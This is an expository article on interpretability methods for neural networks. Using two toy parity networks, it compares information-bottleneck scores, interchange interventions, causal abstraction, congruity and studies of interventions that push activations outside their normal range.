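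Heatmaps can mislead in a similar way. If a classifier can recognise a train from either the locomotive or the tracks alone, the method can assign all the bits to the tracks and none to the locomotive. The guarantee still holds, because the locomotive was not necessary for that decision. But the classifier may depend entirely on the locomotive in another photograph where snow covers the tracks.

In concept models, people choose the concepts, but training determines which evidence the network uses to predict them. If the animals with wings in the training images are exactly the ones with feathers, the component for wings can respond to feathers alone. It predicts its concept perfectly on these images and has no surplus information, so neither part of the training objective penalizes it. But it would miss the wings in a picture of a bat, because bats have no feathers.

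## What can tell apart mechanisms that the score cannot?

Replacing one hidden value is enough to tell apart the two parity networks that tie on complexity and relevance. Each network outputs the XOR of its two hidden values, which are (x₁ XOR x₂) and x₃ in network P, and x₁ and (x₂ XOR x₃) in network Q.

On the input 000, both networks have the hidden values 0 and 0, and both output 0. On 010, the first hidden value is 1 in P and 0 in Q. If we run both networks on 000 again but replace the first hidden value with its value from the run on 010, P's output changes to 1 and Q's stays at 0.

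Other replacements give these results:

| Input that supplies the first hidden value | P's output on 000 | Q's output on 000 |
|---|---|---|
| 010 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 0 | 1 |
| 001 | 0 | 0 |

The outputs differ whenever the two inputs have different values of x₂, as they do in 32 of the 64 possible pairs. Replacing one hidden value with the value from a different input shows how the rest of the network responds, which the bottleneck score does not show.

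### When an algorithm describes a network

This kind of replacement is an interchange intervention. The network runs on a base input, and some of its internal values come from a run on a source input. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such experiments justify describing a network as an algorithm. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, present it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. (This is a different Geiger from the author of the 2020 review of information planes.)

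The comparison starts with an alignment, which gives each variable in the algorithm its own group of neurons and a rule for translating the group's activations into the variable's value. It can ignore the remaining neurons. Write τ for the translation of a whole network state and ω(i) for the algorithm's counterpart of an intervention i on the network. The algorithm is an exact abstraction if, for every intervention that has a counterpart,

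$$\tau(\text{network after } i) = \text{algorithm after } \omega(i)$$

Changing the network and then translating its state must give the same result as making the corresponding change in the algorithm. Both the intermediate variables and the output have to match.

One algorithm computes v = x₁ XOR x₂ and then outputs v XOR x₃. If v is aligned with the first hidden neuron, P matches the algorithm's output for all 64 pairs of base and source, but Q matches it for only 32. No other alignment with Q's hidden layer is exact, because the inputs 000 and 011 produce the same values in that layer even though v is 0 for 000 and 1 for 011.

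Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. It is 100% for P and 50% for Q. If the base and the source are always the same input, this measure reduces to ordinary accuracy, and Q also scores 100%.

A variable may be spread over several neurons. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network that computes whether two bits are both 1, with the bits rotated by 20 degrees across its two hidden neurons. Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Replacing the base's first bit with the source's should change the output from 0 to 1. Replacing the first neuron instead gives a state corresponding to bits of 0.88 and 1.32, and the output stays at 0. The intervention works if we undo the rotation, replace the bit and rotate back. Distributed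 alignment search, the method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), learns such a rotation from data. It can therefore be used to find the same variable in two layers that are rotations of each other, without treating every pair of layers with equal scores as the same.

### A bottleneck that counts effects

Another approach builds interventions into the score itself. Ordinary relevance measures how much observing T reveals about Y, but the two may be related only through a common cause. A barometer needle, for example, predicts storms because air pressure affects both. If the needle has two equally likely positions and perfectly predicts whether there will be a storm, its relevance is 1 bit, even though moving it by hand does not change the weather.

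Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, replace relevance with a measure of control and minimise

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I_c(Y\,|\,do(T))$$

The last term is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y from setting T:

$$I_c(Y\,|\,do(T)) = H(Y) - \sum_t p^\star(t)\,H(Y\,|\,do(T=t))$$

For the needle at β = 2, keeping the reading gives an ordinary objective of 1 − 2 = −1, which is better than the 0 for a constant. Under the causal objective, keeping the reading gives 1 − 0 = 1, so the constant is better.

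T is only a summary of X, so setting it needs a definition. Simoes and colleagues take it to mean choosing an input x that fits the value t and setting X to x. They choose x with probability

$$p^\star(x|t) = \frac{p(t|x)\,p^\star(x)}{\sum_{x'} p(t|x')\,p^\star(x')}$$

Here p* is a distribution over possible interventions, and the paper uses a uniform one. The effect of setting T is then the average effect of these settings of X.

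The most complex example has four possible mutations in mice and a target related to body mass. Either of the first two mutations alone adds 1 to the target. Together they add 4, or 3 if the third mutation is also present. The fourth has no effect. But the third and fourth are more common in a lighter strain, so both help to predict mass.

Simoes and colleagues gave both methods four codewords and put no weight on complexity. The causal method found the four groups of mutations with different effects in 95% of runs. The ordinary method put all mice with the first two mutations together, whether or not they had the third. It used the codeword this freed for mice that had the third and fourth mutations but neither of the others. In the model, 84% of those mice belong to the lighter strain, so the group is useful for prediction even though the two mutations that define it have no effect by themselves.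 A direct calculation from the printed probabilities gives this grouping 0.003 bits more relevance than the causal one, so its ordinary score is slightly higher.

A smaller example from the paper is less convincing. Two bits affect the target only through their sum, so 01 and 10 have the same effect, but a common cause makes them differ in what they predict. With three codewords, the ordinary method grouped 01 with 00. Under the printed probabilities, that grouping has a relevance of 0.53 bits, compared with 0.61 for the causal grouping of 01 with 10, so the optimiser probably stopped at a local optimum. With four codewords and a high β, the two methods would give different groupings even at their optima, because the ordinary one would keep 01 and 10 apart.

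The causal method needs to know the distribution of Y after each setting of X. Experiments can provide this, or researchers can sometimes calculate it from observations. Simoes and colleagues assume that they have measured a *backdoor set* Z, a set of variables that accounts for the non-causal association between X and Y. In the mouse example, Z is the strain. The formula is then

$$p(y\,|\,do(t)) = \sum_z p(z) \sum_x p(y|x,z)\,p^\star(x|t)$$

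Using the formula does not require the full causal graph, but it does require a record of the strain. The optimisation is also harder. Simoes and colleagues found no counterpart to the 1999 iterative algorithm and used gradient descent, with random jumps for the harder examples.

The causal bottleneck doesn't separate P from Q. When experimenters choose all the input bits at random, the input and the target have no common cause, so observing an input and setting it give the same distribution over the target. The hidden layers of P and Q therefore each still have 2 bits of complexity and 1 bit of control over the parity.

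It could help with the earlier example of a layer that the output bypasses. If X is that layer's activations and Y is the network's output, the layer has high relevance but no control. Researchers would not need a backdoor set, since they can set the activations directly. P and Q would still get the same score, because both compute their output as the XOR of the two hidden values. Telling them apart also requires tracing each hidden value back to the input that produced it, as an interchange intervention does.

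### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Interchange interventions require a candidate algorithm, which may not be available for a complex task. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to determine whether two networks share an algorithm without first describing it.

Sun and Toneva define an interpretation as an algorithm that abstracts a network's circuit at a chosen level of detail. Its implementations are all the circuits it describes under the allowed alignments. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. For approximate equivalence, they use the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any implementation of either interpretation to the nearest implementation of the other.

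Nobody can list every implementation, so their measure, *congruity*, uses a sample:

1. Make variants of each network by changing components that don't matter for the task.
2. Measure how well linear maps can turn one network's activations into another's, and the reverse.
3. Check whether the first network is closer to its own variant than to the second network. Do the same starting from the second network.
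4. Repeat with other variants and calculate 1 − |s − 1|, where s is the sum of the two proportions of cases in which a network was closer to its own variant.

If the networks share an interpretation, a variant should be closer about half the time, so s and congruity are both 1. If variants are closer in 80% of cases in both directions, s is 1.6 and congruity is 0.4. If variants are always closer, congruity is 0.

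The theorems relate the distance between interpretations, d(A₁, A₂), to the distance r between the two networks' representations. Under their assumptions,

$$\frac{r - s_0}{L+1} \;\le\; d(A_1,A_2) \;\le\; \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + r + s_0 + 2\omega$$

κ₁ and κ₂ are the greatest distances between two implementations of the same interpretation, and L limits how much a small change in a circuit can change its representation. The error in recovering the relevant parts of a circuit from its representation is at most ω. The term s₀ combines the difference between the networks' outputs with the errors of two sets of linear maps, one from each layer to the output and one from the output back to each layer.

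If r = 5, s₀ = 1 and L = 1, the interpretations are at least 2 apart, so very different representations can rule out a shared interpretation. Similar representations are weaker evidence for a shared interpretation, because even with r = 0 the upper bound is κ₁ + κ₂ + s₀ + 2ω, which is large if one interpretation covers very different circuits. A third theorem shows that comparing variants can fail if variants of one network differ too much, or if a network with another interpretation happens to have similar representations.

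The errors in s₀ are small when a layer contains the output in linear form and little else. Such a layer resembles a sufficient and minimal representation, with the network's own output as the target. The hidden layers of P and Q are far from this, since they have a surplus bit and no linear map can extract the parity from them. We would therefore learn little about these two networks from the bounds.

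Sun and Toneva first tested congruity on a task with known answers, deciding whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. They designed four procedures that sort the numbers and two that look for duplicates by counting. For each procedure, they generated 100 transformers, all more than 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same procedure. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting. This is good evidence that congruity can detect differences that accuracy does not, at least when the variants are reliable.

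Sun and Toneva then used the names task on which Bian and colleagues had tested their circuits. Earlier researchers had found one circuit in two sizes of GPT-2 and a different one in the Pythia models. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier findings, but models in a family also share training data and design, which could by themselves make their representations similar. Two pairs of models from different families had unexpectedly high congruity, which Sun and Toneva could not explain. The method did not require researchers to name the algorithm, but they still had to find a circuit first, because the method used the earlier circuits to determine which components it could change.

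A third experiment compared GPT-2's general next-token prediction with its ability to name a word's part of speech. Average congruity was 0.48, but it was higher when the next token was a closing bracket, a closing quotation mark or the punctuation at the end of a sentence. It was no higher for articles and prepositions. Sun and Toneva had expected this pattern because closing a bracket or a sentence depends mainly on grammar. The match is suggestive, but they had no known mechanism to check the result against.

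### Interventions outside the normal range

The replacements in P and Q create only combinations of hidden values that also occur in ordinary runs. In larger networks, interventions can create combinations that never occur in ordinary runs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show this with activations that fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on the disc's edge, but combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from the centre. They also measured shifts away from the usual distribution of activations for three common intervention methods, including distributed alignment search.

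Some shifts are harmless because they don't affect the later layers. Others can activate a pathway that the network never uses on ordinary inputs. If that pathway produces the predicted output, the experiment seems to confirm the algorithm for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues reduced the shifts by adding a penalty when training the alignment, but they describe this method as a first step.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested this danger by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every prompt in the benchmark, so the models' decisions didn't change. When an intervention succeeded, Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to see whether the success had depended on them. They tested distributed alignment search on a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she". In 81–100% of its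 successes, pathways that drove neurons outside their normal range supplied most of the effect. The search optimises for the right output, so it tends to find any route that produces it.

Measuring how far the altered activations were from normal ones did not reveal which successes depended on a planted pathway. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures did worse than chance. A better test forced later neurons back into the ranges they have in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when individual neurons had left their normal range. When only the combination of their values was abnormal, it scored between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

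Planted pathways show only that the failure is possible. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on individual neurons outside their normal range. The figure was about 30% in one test of subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, but Liu and Chen had excluded the directions that normally carry the answer from the search. They treat these cases as possible examples of a wrong mechanism. The check would miss pathways in which every neuron stays within its normal range.

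Some experiments deliberately put the network in an abnormal state. In the duplicate-bit example, only an input that never occurs in the data, such as 10, can distinguish a network that reads the first bit from one that reads the second. The result of such an experiment is stronger evidence of how the network would behave in new conditions than of which internal steps it uses in familiar ones.

### Several algorithms can pass

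A hidden layer that copies x₁, x₂ and x₃ is compatible with both parity algorithms. One alignment re-encodes the layer as x₁ XOR x₂, x₂ and x₃. This is a bijection, so we can replace the first value with its value on the source input and convert the result back into three input bits. If the later layers compute parity correctly, the network's output matches the output of the algorithm that starts with x₁ XOR x₂ for every base and source. Re-encoding the layer as x₁, x₂ XOR x₃ and x₃ matches the other algorithm just as perfectly. The alignment itself computes the intermediate value, just as a flexible probe can compute an answer from a copy of the input.

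In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved much more generally that any network can match any algorithm if alignments can be arbitrarily complex, under fairly weak assumptions, including that different inputs give different activations. On the names task, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy with randomly initialised language models. The general result does not hold if alignments must be linear, but some networks may encode variables non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. However, perfect accuracy required less complex alignments as training progressed, so the complexity of the alignment may itself be informative.

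Even with a fixed alignment, the result depends on the choice of interventions. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory of causal abstraction doesn't specify which ones to evaluate. If every base and source in the parity experiment had the same x₂, Q would match P's algorithm perfectly. So 100% accuracy on a sample of interventions doesn't establish a match on the rest, especially if the sample leaves out the cases where rival algorithms give different outputs.

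### What a bottleneck score can add

An information score can rule out some algorithms without any intervention on the network. If an algorithm requires a layer T to hold an intermediate variable v, then T must determine v, so I(T;v) must equal H(v). For v = x₁ XOR x₂, the hidden layer has 1 bit of information about v in P and none in Q, so measuring information about v instead of the final answer separates the two networks. But finding that I(T;v) equals H(v) would not show that the network uses v, since a layer that copies the input also determines v.

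Complexity can also show how informative a successful alignment is. If a layer keeps every input distinct, a flexible alignment can compute any intermediate value from it. If the layer merges inputs, as Q's hidden layer does, it rules out every algorithm that needs to distinguish them at that point. This check is most useful for quantised or very small layers, since ordinary ones rarely merge inputs.

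Mutual information can also help decide where to intervene. In *NeuCEPT*, Vu, Nguyen and Thai (2022) work backwards from a prediction, searching each layer for a limited set of neurons with the most information about those chosen in the next layer. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so they use an approximation that controls how many of the selected neurons are likely to be wrong. They then cluster the activations of these neurons to look for different mechanisms behind the same prediction.

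For example, one study compared two networks that label handwritten digits as even or odd. One had first learned to recognise all ten digits, and the other had started from random weights. Their outputs and the usual heatmaps of important pixels looked similar, but the last-layer activations of the network with earlier training formed clearer clusters for individual digits. This suggests that it recognises a digit before deciding whether it is even. To test this by replacing activations, researchers would need a second output that depends on the digit itself. If they replaced the activations for a 4 with those for an 8, the network should still answer "even", and with those for a 7 it should switch to "odd", whether it represents the digit or only its evenness.
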